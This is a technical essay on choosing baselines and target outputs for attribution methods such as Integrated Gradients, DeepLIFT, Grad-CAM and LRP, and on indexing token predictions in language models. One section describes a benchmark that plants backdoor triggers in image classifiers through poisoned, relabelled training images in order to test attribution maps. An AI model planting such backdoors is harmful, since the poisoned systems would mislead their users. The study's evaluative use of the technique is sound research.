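Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline's score is near zero. If it is, the attributions add up to roughly the output itself, and a reader can ignore the baseline. In their chemistry example, pairs of bonded atoms contribute 46% of a molecule's prediction score. Such a percentage makes sense only if the baseline's score is close to zero.

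The advice suits a probability. For other targets, zero has a different meaning:

- A log-probability of 0 means that the model is certain of the class, which is the opposite of neutral.
- Log-odds of 0 mean that the class has a probability of one half. If 1,000 classes are equally probable, the log-odds of each are about −6.9.
- A logit of 0 has no fixed meaning, because of shift invariance. A constant added to every logit cancels when the method subtracts the baseline score, so it doesn't affect the attributions.
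- A difference of 0 between two logits means that the two classes are tied.

A baseline is commonly considered neutral if the model gives the class being explained a probability near zero, or if it gives all classes equal probability. With 1,000 classes, equal probabilities are 0.001 each, so the same baseline can meet both criteria. This isn't possible with two classes, where equal probabilities are 0.5 each. A baseline that gives "negative" a probability near zero also gives "positive" a probability near one, so by the first criterion it can't be neutral for both classes.

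A baseline can also look neutral for one target but not for another. Suppose the three-class model had a constant of 2 in its dog logit. At an input of zeros, the cat logit would still be 0, but the probability of dog would be 0.787 and that of cat only 0.107. Without that constant, an image with only fur is neutral for cat minus dog, since both logits are 3, but not for the cat logit.

#### A low score is not enough

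A baseline image can have a low score without being empty. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a picture of a microscope, altered very slightly so that the network gives "elephant" a score of zero. If that picture were the baseline, an attribution for "elephant" could include traces of the microscope. They therefore also want the baseline to contain no signal, and suggest a black image for object recognition. Random noise would also work, but a black image may give cleaner pictures of edges.

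Integrated Gradients multiplies each accumulated gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a pixel that matches the baseline scores zero even if it affects the output. A black baseline therefore gives black pixels a score of zero. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that maps with a zero baseline mostly fail to highlight dark objects. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) treats the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradients as two components. Plotting them separately would show whether a dark pixel scored low because its accumulated gradient was small or because it was close to black.

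The same multiplication lets a baseline act as a foil. If we explain the three-class model's cat logit using a baseline image of a dog with fur and background but no whiskers, fur and background score 0 because they are the same in both images, and whiskers score 1. Explaining the cat logit minus the dog logit with a baseline of zeros gives the same scores. In a larger network the two approaches would usually give different scores, because the first compares two images and the second compares two classes.

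#### Choosing the baseline from the model's output

A black image may look empty to a person but not be a neutral input for the model. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, proposes searching for a baseline at which the model's probabilities are as nearly equal as possible. On small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, Tan tried every uniform shade as a baseline and compared the resulting maps with a reference map. The best baselines tended to lie near the shade with the most even probabilities. For some networks that shade was close to zero, which may explain why zero often works, but for others it was far away. The evidence is limited because the true attributions were unknown and the reference map was a combination of several other explanation methods.

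Equal probabilities don't settle the baseline either. In the three-class model, an input with fur at 1, whiskers at 0 and background at 3 gives all three classes a logit of 3. Their probabilities are equal, just as they are at zero, but the log-odds attributions for cat are quite different:

| Baseline (fur, whiskers, background) | Fur | Whiskers | Background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.849 | 1 | −0.283 | 1.566 |
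| (1, 0, 3) | 0 | 1 | 0.566 | 1.566 |

With the second baseline, the background counts in favour of cat because the image has less of it than the baseline does. The total attribution doesn't show this change because it is the same for both baselines, which have equal log-odds.

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) also seeks a baseline with equal probabilities. The method starts at the actual image and changes it step by step to make the model's probabilities more even, accumulating the gradients of the chosen class's logit along the way. The final image serves as the baseline, so each input image gets its own. Martino and Tschiatschek add that a user could instead aim for a tie between two selected classes, which would suit a contrastive question.

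Martino and Tschiatschek tested their method on six ImageNet networks. On one measure, a map does better the more closely its scores track the model's confidence as more of a blurred image is restored. Their method scored 0.597 on ResNet-18, compared with 0.443 for Integrated Gradients, and had the best average on five of the six networks. On the standard insertion and deletion tests, which use only the ranking of the pixels, a method that follows a path of increasingly blurred images did better. They suspect that it benefits because the tests also blur the image.

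However, their target, a single logit, fits poorly with their baseline of equal probabilities. Equal probabilities don't determine the logits' common value, so the total for a single logit still depends on any shift shared by all the classes. The log-odds would avoid this. The search may also stop before the probabilities are fully equal, in which case the scores explain the difference from the image it reached.

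Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue that users should fix the input first and accept the model's output for it as the reference, because finding an input that produces a chosen output is extremely hard. They use a black image and show that an object detector still returns class scores and box coordinates for it. Whether the user starts by choosing the input or the output, I think the baseline's content still matters, so the user has to inspect both the image and the output.

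### Saturation along the path

Integrated Gradients is meant to work even when the target has gone flat at the input. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tested how much of the attribution map comes from the part of the path where the target is still changing. They used three ImageNet networks, with the labelled class's logit as the target and a baseline of zeros. For each image, they split the integral at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its rise.

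By completeness, the scores from before the split add up to 90% of the change and those from after it to 10%. Individual scores can still be large after the split if positive and negative ones cancel. Averaged over 2,500 images, the results were:

| Network | Position of the split (0 to 1) | Size of the later scores relative to the earlier ones | Faithfulness, earlier part | Faithfulness, whole path | Faithfulness, later part |
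|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.280 | 2.48 | 0.284 | 0.249 | 0.157 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.382 | 1.77 | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.088 |
| VGG-19 | 0.489 | 1.73 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.081 |

So the flat part of the path influences the map more than the part where the logit rises, even though it contributes only a tenth of the total. When the path was split at 99% of the rise, the scores from the later part were still larger for Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, but not for VGG-19.

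The faithfulness columns show the gap between the effect of removing the highest-ranked pixels first and the effect of removing the lowest-ranked first. A larger gap is better. Maps from the earlier part did best on all three networks. They also changed less when Miglani and colleagues added small amounts of noise to the image. But a map that stops at the split explains a faded version of the image and leaves out any feature that affects the logit only when the image is near full strength.

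#### How the target affects saturation

These experiments used logits, so the flattening happened inside the network, before the softmax. A softmax can add more. Multiplying all the weights in the three-class model by 10 shows its effect, because the logits of that model are linear and never flatten:

| Target | Fur | Whiskers | Background | Share of the path needed for 90% of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
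| Logit | 30 | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| Probability | 0.233 | 0.511 | −0.078 | 26% |
| Log-probability | 0.468 | 0.786 | −0.156 | 22% |
| Log-odds | 1.040 | 10 | −0.347 | 89% |

The probability and its logarithm rise almost entirely in the first quarter of the path, where fur still favors cat over car. The log-odds keep rising to the end, and over most of that distance only whiskers contribute. Whiskers therefore score 9.6 times as much as fur for the log-odds, but only 2.2 times for the probability. With the original weights, both ratios were about 1.2.

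Integrating along the path also makes the probability usable as a target. The gradient of the probability with respect to whiskers is only 0.00045 at the input, but Integrated Gradients attributes 0.511 to whiskers.

Miglani and colleagues note that attributing the probability can even reduce the noise from the flat region, because its gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), which is small when p is close to 1. If the probability levels off at an intermediate value, the factor stays large and does not reduce the noise. They recommend plotting the output and the size of the gradient along the path.

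#### Other paths

Later methods bend the path to try to avoid the flat, saturated region. *IG2* (2024) compares its path with that of Guided Integrated Gradients, an earlier method that chooses its path from the size of each feature's gradient. Both avoid the saturated region, and the *IG2* path leaves it sooner. *IG2* also constructs a separate baseline for each input, so its maps differ from ordinary ones partly because they explain a different change in the target. Changing only the path, with both ends fixed, divides the same total attribution differently among the features.

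### Baselines for text

Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues replace every token's embedding with zeros. They acknowledge that this isn't a valid input but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents a word of no importance. In their translation example, they leave the markers for the start and end of the sentence unchanged in the baseline, so the markers score zero, as does any token that is the same in the input and the baseline.

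Many models also have special tokens that could serve as a baseline. Padding tokens fill out short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. Mask tokens hide words that models such as BERT learn to predict during training. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists zeros, padding, masks and the mean of all embeddings as options for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The stated aim is to choose a baseline for which the model's output is as close to zero as possible.

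#### Padding and mask tokens

Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues for using the mask token as the baseline instead of padding. The padding embedding is untrained, so it could happen to lie close to a particular word. The mask replaced all kinds of words during training, so it should not be especially close to any of them. Enguehard tested both baselines on three BERT-family models and three sets of film reviews, and the mask did better on all three measures for every model and dataset. One measure was how far the prediction fell after the highest-scoring 20% of tokens were masked. For DistilBERT on the IMDB reviews, it fell by 0.534 with the mask baseline and 0.186 with padding. However, the measures work by hiding tokens, which may favour the mask baseline.

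Bastings and colleagues had a more independent test, since they knew which tokens determined the label. For BERT, the average share of the top-ranked places that went to those tokens, over nine combinations of dataset and token pattern, was:

| Baseline | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Padding | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Mask | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The mask was the best baseline on average, and the logit did at least as well as the probability with each baseline, but the plain size of the gradient did much better, at 0.98. For an older recurrent network, zeros with the logit gave the best average, 0.88, so the ranking of baselines depends on the model. Each figure comes from a single training run.

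The two results for the zero baseline match each other and those of gradient times input, possibly because BERT rescales the embeddings to a standard size before its first layer. If the attribution shrinks the embeddings towards zero before this step, the rescaling undoes it. The rest of the model then receives the same values at every point on the path except the baseline, so the path adds no information beyond the gradient at the input.

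#### Paths between words

The points between a baseline and a word are mixtures that don't correspond to any real word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) therefore keeps the path close to real words, and it uses a mask baseline. On one set of film reviews with DistilBERT, masking the top tokens lowered the prediction by 0.389 with this method and by 0.248 with ordinary Integrated Gradients. Enguehard reports almost the same drop for ordinary Integrated Gradients with a padding baseline, 0.251, but a drop of 0.445 with a mask baseline. Comparisons between papers are rough, but the change of baseline may explain the improvement better than the change of path.

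Enguehard's method changes one word of a sentence at a time and leaves the rest intact. Each word's score explains the difference in the model's output between the full sentence and the sentence with that word masked. Because every word has its own baseline, the scores don't add up to any single difference. The method performed about equally well with padding and mask tokens as baselines. It requires more computation as the number of words grows.

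#### Models without a mask token

Language models that generate text from left to right usually have no mask token. Enguehard suggests padding as the baseline for them, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest padding or zeros. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that left-to-right models never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information, and it uses a mask baseline for a model trained with masks. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares attribution maps computed with and without a path from zero and concludes that the unfamiliar inputs along the path distort the attributions. A trained mask solves only part of this problem, because the model was trained on the mask and on words but not on the mixtures of the two along the path.

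For generated text, the user also has to decide whether the baseline replaces the tokens that the model wrote earlier.

#### Averages over several baselines

Expected Gradients, which Martino and Tschiatschek describe in their review of earlier work, runs Integrated Gradients from many baselines, usually samples from the data, and averages the maps. The scores then sum to the target's value at the input minus its average over the baselines. For a sentiment classifier, this would explain why a review scores higher than a typical review, which may be easier to interpret than a comparison with a row of padding. A mean embedding differs from this because it is a single artificial point, where the model's output needn't equal its average output.

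Averaging attributions over baselines reduces the dependence on any one baseline but can hide disagreement. For the two equal-probability baselines in the three-class model, the average log-odds scores are 0.425 for fur, 1 for whiskers and 0.142 for background. The average background score is positive, but the score has opposite signs in the two maps. Showing the spread along with the average would reveal this.

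### Reading the score at the baseline

Before interpreting an attribution map, a user should run the model on the baseline and record the target output and the probabilities of the other classes. This takes one forward pass. The target class has to be the one chosen for the actual input, even if the model predicts a different class at the baseline.

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a text made only of padding a 0.90 probability of being positive. If a real review gets 0.95, the scores for "positive" add up to just 0.05. If another review gets 0.60, they add up to −0.30. The model still classifies that review as positive, but the attribution map will contain more evidence against the label than for it. The map is correct as a comparison with padding, but it would mislead anyone who read it as explaining why the model classified the review as positive. A small convergence delta wouldn't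 reveal the problem, because it shows only that the scores add up to approximately the difference between the two outputs.

The score can also depend on the length of the text. Sinha Roy and Kundu report the model's output for baselines of different lengths:

| Baseline | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All masks | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
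| All padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

They prefer the mask because its output is close to zero for longer texts, but for a single token it is hardly better than padding. They don't specify which output they measured. Some values exceed 1, so the output can't be a probability. If it is a logit, a value near zero doesn't show that the classes are equally probable. A user would need to compare it with the other class's logit, and repeat the comparison for texts of a different length.

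## Which output suits which attribution method

The recommended output differs between attribution methods. Saliency maps and Grad-CAM start from a class's logit, while the advice for Integrated Gradients is to use the probability. Some of these recommendations follow from how the method works, but others are conventions. Tutorials and software often use a different output from the one recommended.

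### Saliency and class activation maps

Saliency and Grad-CAM work with any differentiable output, so neither requires a logit. Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit because a high probability can come from low scores for the other classes.

Grad-CAM++ does need a particular kind of target. It refines Grad-CAM by giving each position in a feature map its own weight, which it computes from a ratio of second and third derivatives. In a ReLU network the logit is usually a piecewise linear function of the activations, so those derivatives are zero and the ratio would be 0/0. The method therefore uses exp(z), the exponentiated logit. If g is the logit's gradient at one position, the first three derivatives of exp(z) there are

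exp(z) · g, exp(z) · g² and exp(z) · g³

In Grad-CAM++, the factor exp(z) cancels from the ratio and otherwise only rescales the map, so the method still explains the logit. The exponentiated score doesn't compare the classes as a softmax does, so a term shared by all the logits can still change the map.

### Integrated Gradients

For Integrated Gradients, a how-to page by the method's authors states that attribution for multi-class models "must be computed from this softmax output and not the 'logits' tensor", but Captum's text tutorial used the logit. A Captum user quoted the page and pointed out the conflict in a 2020 GitHub issue, copied in Lightrun's *Comment on IG tutorial on text*.

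Captum's tutorial *IMDB TorchText Interpret* attributes the raw output of a network that classifies film reviews. It applies a sigmoid only to report the prediction, such as 0.96 for "It was a fantastic performance !". The advice for multi-class models doesn't strictly apply to this network because it has a single output. Its logit is already the log-odds of a positive review, and there is no second logit that could share a hidden term with it. With Integrated Gradients, the logit and the probability can still give different attribution maps.

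The scale of the tutorial's attributions could mislead readers. The attributions sum to a change in the log-odds, and a probability of 0.96 corresponds to log-odds of about 3.2. The tutorial then divides the attributions by their norm, so the displayed scores sum to neither the change in log-odds nor the change in probability. The target is always the positive class, even for "That is a terrible movie", so a word that supports the model's negative prediction should get a negative score.

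### DeepLIFT

In the code repository *DeepLIFT*, Kundaje Lab recommends explaining the logits of any model that ends in a sigmoid or a softmax, which is the opposite of the advice for Integrated Gradients. The repository refers to the DeepLIFT paper for the reason, which comes from completeness.

Suppose a model adds two features and passes the sum through a sigmoid, and the baseline sets both features to 0. The probability at the baseline is 0.5, so the scores can never add up to more than 0.5. With inputs of 10 and 0, the first feature gets a score of almost 0.5. With inputs of 20 and 20, each feature gets 0.25, so the first feature's score halves even though its value has doubled. If the target is the logit, the first feature's score rises from 10 to 20, which makes scores comparable between inputs.

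Integrated Gradients has the same upper limit because it also satisfies completeness. The two recommendations therefore reflect different priorities more than differences between the methods. Explaining a probability makes the total easy to interpret, while explaining a logit makes it easier to compare a feature's contribution across inputs.

#### Subtracting the average logit

For a softmax, Kundaje Lab also suggests shifting the logits so that they sum to zero across the classes. A feature that raises every logit equally then gets a score of zero. An efficient way to shift the logits is to subtract the average of the classes' last-layer weights from each class's weights.

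In the three-class model, the correction changes the cat scores for fur, whiskers and background from (3, 1, 0) to (1, 0.67, −0.33). These are two thirds of the scores from contrasting cat with the mean of its rivals, (1.5, 1, −0.5). With C classes the ratio is always (C − 1)/C, so the correction shares that contrast's weakness of giving improbable classes as much weight as close rivals.

The correction removes any term shared by all the logits if the user subtracts the average logit itself. Centring the last layer's weights instead wouldn't fix the altered VGG19 described earlier, because its extra term bypasses that layer.

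#### Passing contributions through a softmax

Shrikumar and colleagues define the Rescale rule for nonlinearities with a single input. A softmax has one input per class, so software that explains a probability has to extend the rule somehow. Captum's code has two extensions, one for a softmax that the developer wrote as a layer of the model and one for a softmax written as a function call. Working through both by hand for the probability of cat, with a baseline of zeros, gives very different results:

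| DeepLIFT target | Fur | Whiskers | Background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Probability, softmax as a layer | 0.279 | 0.093 | 0 | 0.372 |
| Probability, softmax as a function call | 0.149 | 0 | 0.223 | 0.372 |

The layer version treats the probability of cat as if it depended only on the cat logit. It divides the rise in probability, 0.372, by the rise in the logit, 4, and multiplies the cat logit's attribution scores by the result. The map is therefore a rescaled logit map, so it contains no information about dogs or cars.

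The function version gives wrong attributions because it first subtracts the largest logit from all of them to avoid very large exponentials. The cat logit is the largest, so it becomes 0, the same as at the baseline, and the rule assigns it no influence. The car logit rises from 0 to 1, but after the subtraction it appears to fall from 0 to −3. The background therefore gets credit for making "cat" more probable, when it makes "cat" less probable.

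Both totals are correct, so the convergence delta would be zero in both cases. Integrated Gradients gives 0.203, 0.237 and −0.068 for the same change in probability. DeepLIFT scores that compare classes should be computed for each logit and then subtracted, which involves no softmax.

Captum's softmax rule also used to subtract an average. That correction is meant for contributions to logits, but the rule applied it to contributions to a probability. The current code omits it. The change also matters inside transformers, because each attention layer contains a softmax, and choosing a logit as the target avoids only the final one. In a 2020 discussion copied by Lightrun, a user who applied DeepLIFT to a 12-layer BERT model got a convergence delta of 1,294,020. Changes to the model and the softmax rule reduced its size to about 8.5, which is still larger than any change in a probability could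 be.

### The starting relevance in LRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation begins by assigning a relevance to the output neuron, normally the class's logit. Starting from the probability instead rescales the map but doesn't make it explain the probability, because the method distributes any starting value in the same proportions. For example, starting from 0.705 instead of 4 changes the cat scores from (3, 1, 0) to (0.529, 0.176, 0).

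Starting from the probability instead of the logit can also reverse the signs. Suppose a class has a probability of 0.1 and a logit of −2, made up of contributions of 1 and −3. The basic rule returns 1 and −3 when it starts from the logit, but −0.05 and 0.15 when it starts from the probability, so the feature that supports the class appears to count against it.

Softmax-gradient LRP brings in the other classes by giving every output neuron a starting relevance, equal to the derivative of the chosen probability with respect to that neuron's logit:

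R(c) = p(c) · (1 − p(c)), and R(k) = −p(c) · p(k) for every other class k

When cat is the class being explained, the starting relevances are 0.208 for cat, −0.183 for dog and −0.025 for car. The negative values are proportional to the weights in the softmax-weighted contrast. The three relevances sum to zero, so the feature scores also sum to zero and can't be read as parts of the probability.

In the three-class model, the basic rule gives scores of −0.027 for fur, 0.052 for whiskers and −0.025 for background. Fur has the wrong sign, since more fur makes "cat" slightly more probable. This happens because the rule splits cat's starting relevance of 0.208 between fur and whiskers but assigns all of dog's −0.183 to fur. Multiplying each starting relevance by its own logit would fix this and make the scores equal gradient times input for the probability (0.074, 0.208 and −0.025). Without this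 correction, the variant is still useful for separating classes whose ordinary LRP maps look alike, but a negative score doesn't always mean that a feature lowers the probability.

### What the software explains by default

Most software explains whatever the model returns. Keras models often include the softmax, while PyTorch models usually return logits because PyTorch's standard cross-entropy loss takes them as input.

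According to Seldon's documentation, the `target` argument in its explanation library Alibi selects which element of the model's output to explain, but not whether that element is a logit or a probability. The handwritten-digit model in Seldon's *Integrated gradients for MNIST* has a layer named "logits" followed by a softmax, and the example passes the whole model, so it explains the probability. For a DistilBERT sentiment classifier that returns logits, Seldon adds a wrapper that converts them to probabilities with a softmax. Both examples follow the advice to explain probabilities when using Integrated Gradients.

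*Model interpretability with Integrated Gradients* (Nain, 2020), a Keras tutorial, also explains a softmax output. The image network Xception gives "African elephant" a probability of 0.887, and the tutorial uses that output for both plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. The explanation library Xplique also uses the model's last layer by default. But its documentation for Integrated Gradients recommends the layer before the softmax, which contradicts the paper that introduced the method.

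| Software | Output explained in the example or by default | Written advice |
|---|---|---|
| Captum, Integrated Gradients page | Probability | Not given there |
| Captum, film-review tutorial | Logit | Not given there |
| Captum, DeepLIFT example | Probability | Not given there |
| Alibi, both examples | Probability | Not given there |
| Keras tutorial | Probability | Softmax output |
| Xplique, Integrated Gradients | Last layer | Layer before the softmax |
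| DeepLIFT repository | Last layer in the sample code | Logits |

For the last row, the comments in the repository's sample code advise setting the target layer to −2, which selects the logits in a model that ends with a softmax layer. But the code just below the comments passes −1, the last layer, so a user who copies it for such a model will explain the probability instead of the logits.

Users can override all of these defaults. In Captum and Alibi, they can wrap the model in a function that returns the number they want. Xplique accepts a custom function of the model, the input and the target class, and this function could return the log-odds or a difference between two logits.

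### A test with planted triggers

Few experiments compare logits and probabilities across several methods. In a useful one, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in image classifiers so that they knew which pixels caused a prediction (*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*).

To plant a backdoor, they added a pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images and changed those images' labels to one fixed class. After training, the network still classified ordinary images normally but assigned almost any image with the trigger to the fixed class. The datasets were CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and ImageNet, and the networks were ResNets. With a half-transparent trigger, the results were:

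| Dataset | Accuracy without a backdoor | Accuracy with a backdoor, clean images | Triggered images assigned to the fixed class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 92.8% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 97.3% | 97.0% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 72.4% | 71.7% | 99.8% |

The trigger is therefore the main cause of the prediction, and a good attribution map should highlight it. Yang and colleagues took the highest-scoring pixels in each map, as many as the trigger covered, and replaced them with the corresponding pixels from the clean image. If the map highlighted the trigger, this should stop the attack. They measured how often the network still predicted the fixed class, and what share of the trigger's pixels the map had highlighted. Restoring clean pixels keeps the image more realistic than blacking pixels out, as many deletion tests do.

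One comparison covered nine methods in three groups. Explaining the probability worked better than explaining the logit for methods based on class activation maps, including Grad-CAM, while the logit worked better for Integrated Gradients and related methods. For plain gradients and similar methods, neither output was consistently better for stopping a backdoor attack, although explaining the logit helped locate the trigger. The comparison did not include LRP or DeepLIFT.

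In such a test, each target might score best only when recovery is measured in that same quantity. To check this, Yang and colleagues measured recovery in both logits and probabilities, and the methods' relative performance within each dataset stayed the same.

#### Possible reasons for the split

The Grad-CAM result is consistent with the algebra. An image of a dog with a trigger contains evidence for both the dog's class and the fixed class. The probability map subtracts the other classes' maps from the fixed class's map, so the trigger should stand out.

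For Integrated Gradients, the cause may be saturation along the path. A backdoored network can become certain of the fixed class while the image is still faint, and the probability then barely changes over most of the path. The BERT results of Bastings and colleagues also fit this explanation, but neither study tested it directly.

Yang and colleagues also found that the gap between the two targets narrowed as the number of classes grew. They suggest that a softmax over many classes spreads the probability more evenly. I doubt this, because the backdoored networks assigned nearly every triggered image to one class, probably with high confidence. The three datasets also differ in image size and content, so the number of classes may not be the cause.

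#### Does this contradict Lerma and Lucas?

Lerma and Lucas advise against logits because adding the same term to every logit can change the gradients without changing any prediction. They are concerned with whether the predictions determine the attribution map. Yang and colleagues' benchmark favors logits for Integrated Gradients, which seems to conflict with this advice, but it tests instead whether the map finds a known cause in networks they trained themselves, with no such term added.

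If someone added the corner term from the altered VGG19 to every logit of a backdoored network, the trigger would still be the correct attribution. The probability map would be as accurate as before, but a logit map could miss the trigger. The benchmark therefore shows that logits can work well in ordinary networks, but not that they will work well in a network of unknown origin.

A contrastive target could offer the advantages of both. Yang and colleagues also tested Wang and Wang's contrast and found that it performed about as well as the logit for Integrated Gradients and related methods. Because the contrast also cancels shared terms, the log-odds is worth trying with these methods.

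The reported Grad-CAM result is harder to interpret because the contrast did worse than the probability, although the softmax-weighted contrast and the probability should give the same map apart from scale. The difference may come from the particular contrast used, from a ReLU applied at a different stage, or from rounding errors at very high confidence.

### Targets by method

The table lists the usual target for each method and the main problem to watch for.

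| Method | Usual target | Reason | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, gradient times input | Logit | Rivals' scores don't affect it | A term shared by all logits changes the map |
| Grad-CAM | Logit | Scores one class on its own | The map can highlight other classes' regions |
| Grad-CAM++ | Exponentiated logit | The formula needs nonzero second and third derivatives | Shared terms still change the map |
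| Integrated Gradients | Probability | The total is a change in probability | With a confident model, a short part of the path can dominate |
| DeepLIFT | Logit minus the average logit | Saturation doesn't cap the scores | Improbable classes count as much as close rivals |
| LRP | Logit | The relevances sum to the class score | Maps for different classes can look alike |
| Softmax-gradient LRP | Derivatives of the probability with respect to all logits | Brings in the rival classes | A feature that raises the probability can score below zero |

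## Selecting one token's prediction

For an ordinary classifier, the user specifies the target by choosing a class and whether to explain its logit, its probability or one of the other options. A language model makes a separate prediction at every position in the text, so the user also has to choose a position. Choosing the wrong position still produces a heatmap, which often looks believable.

### The shape of the output

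A sentiment classifier returns one row of class scores per text, so its output has shape batch × classes, where batch is the number of texts the model processes together. A language model returns a row of scores at every position, with one score for each token in the vocabulary, so its output has shape batch × positions × vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a single text of 20 tokens produces a million scores, and an attribution explains one of them.

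Captum's *FAQ* describes the library's `target` argument as selecting a single number for each example. For a classifier, one index is enough. For outputs with more dimensions, the user passes one index for each dimension after the batch dimension. For a language model, these indices are a position and a token.

The right position depends on the task:

| Task | Output shape | Output position for token t |
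|---|---|---|
| Classifying a whole text | batch × classes | None (one prediction per text) |
| Tagging each token, for example as part of a name | batch × positions × tags | t |
| Filling in a masked token | batch × positions × vocabulary | t |
| Generating text from left to right | batch × positions × vocabulary | t − 1 |

Masked models such as BERT predict a hidden token at the position of the mask. The user has to mask the token first, because otherwise the model can predict it with little use of the context, and the map will probably highlight the token itself. In left-to-right generation, the output at each position predicts the next token, which is why the last row has an offset of one.

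Some models read text but don't generate it. In the PyTorch forum thread *Why do captum's perturbation and IG treat input & target differently?*, a user applied Captum's class for generative models to a BERT model for multiple-choice questions. The call failed because the model has no function for preparing text generation. The model is a classifier that gives each option one score, so the ordinary `target` argument is enough.

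### Reading the score of a generated token

Explaining a generated token takes five steps:

1. Let the model write an answer, or supply one, and keep the list of its tokens.
2. Append the answer to the prompt and run the model on the whole text. The name for this is teacher forcing, a term from training.
3. To explain the token at index t, go to output position t − 1 and take that token's score.
4. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding of each input token.
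5. Reduce each token's list of derivatives to one number.

The second step is necessary because functions that generate text return token indices, which are whole numbers without a gradient. If the user chooses the log-probability, the target is

S = log p(wₜ | w₀, …, wₜ₋₁)

where w₀ is the first token of the prompt. If the prompt has m tokens, the first answer token has index m, and its score is in the row for position m − 1, the last token of the prompt. One run of the model gives the scores of all the answer tokens, but each of them needs its own backward pass.

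The gradient in step 4 is taken with respect to the embedding at one position in the text, not the word's entry in the model's embedding table. Differentiating with respect to the table would sum the gradients from all occurrences of a repeated word.

### A four-token example

A toy language model shows how the indices work. Each word in the text so far adds a fixed amount to the logit of each possible next word:

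| Word in the text | dog | barks | loudly | full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | −1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| barks | 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| loudly | 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |

The prompt is "The dog" and the model continues with "barks loudly", so the four tokens have indices 0 to 3. Teacher forcing gives these logits:

| Output position | Text up to this position | dog | barks | loudly | full stop |
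|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | The dog | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | The dog barks | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | The dog barks loudly | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The word "barks" has index 2, so its prediction is at position 1, where its logit is 4. Other positions give maps that explain something else:

| Position | Token | What the map explains | The | dog | barks | loudly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
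| 1 | barks | "barks" after "The dog" | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | barks | A second "barks" after "The dog barks" | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 0 | barks | "barks" directly after "The" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | loudly | "loudly" after "The dog barks" | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The second row shows the classic off-by-one error of reading a token's score at its own position, which would be correct for tagging. The map still ranks "dog" first, so it looks reasonable. But it also suggests that "barks" lowers the score for its own prediction, when it actually lowers the score for a second "barks". The probability of "barks" is 0.89 at position 1, where it is predicted, and 0.11 at position 2, where it appears.

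The last row shows what happens if the program picks the most probable token at position 2. The result is a correct explanation of "loudly", but a user could easily mistake it for an explanation of "barks".

#### Padding and start markers

Many programs avoid the subtraction by cutting the text off just before the token of interest and reading the output at the last position. This works for a single text, but shorter texts in a batch need padding. If the padding comes at the end, the last position of a short text holds a padding token, and the output there predicts what follows the padding. Inseq, an open-source library for attribution in models that generate text, avoids this problem by putting the padding at the start for left-to-right models.

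Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, often add a marker at the start, which raises every later token's index by one. If the user supplies the answer separately, the tokenizer may add a second marker, which becomes the answer's first token. A version of Captum's source code has a `skip_tokens` argument for removing such markers, but Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* documentation page doesn't list it. Printing each token with its index reveals the extra marker.

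### What causal masking implies

A left-to-right model has a causal mask, which stops each position from using later tokens, so the gradient of any output at position t − 1 with respect to token t or any later token is exactly zero. This holds whether the output is a logit, a probability or a difference between two tokens' scores.

In the toy example, "barks" and "loudly" both score zero when the user correctly explains "barks" from position 1. At position 2, "barks" scores −2, which shows that the program read the output one position too late. The sign of reading one position too early is that the word just before the explained token scores exactly zero, as "dog" does at position 0.

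The zeros reflect the order of the text, not how relevant the later words are. In BERT and other models without a causal mask, words on both sides of a masked token can get nonzero scores.

Sometimes every token scores zero, as happened to a user in the PyTorch forum thread *Integrated Gradients and Text Generation* who was explaining GPT-2's output one token at a time. This can happen if the program reads an output that comes before all the tokens it varies, uses a baseline identical to the input, or reuses stored results from an earlier run. Reusing stored results speeds up generation but can cut the gradient's path back to the prompt.

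### From an embedding to one score

The gradient for each token has as many entries as the token's embedding. A translation example in Inseq's tutorial has 13 source tokens, 12 output tokens and embeddings of 512 entries, so the gradients contain 13 × 12 × 512 numbers. Inseq reduces these to a 13 × 12 table for plotting, with one column for each output token.

Suppose a token's contributions in two embedding dimensions are 3 and −2.9. Their sum is 0.1, while their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, is 4.17. The small sum means that the token has almost no net effect on the target, even though the larger norm shows that the target is sensitive to the token's embedding.

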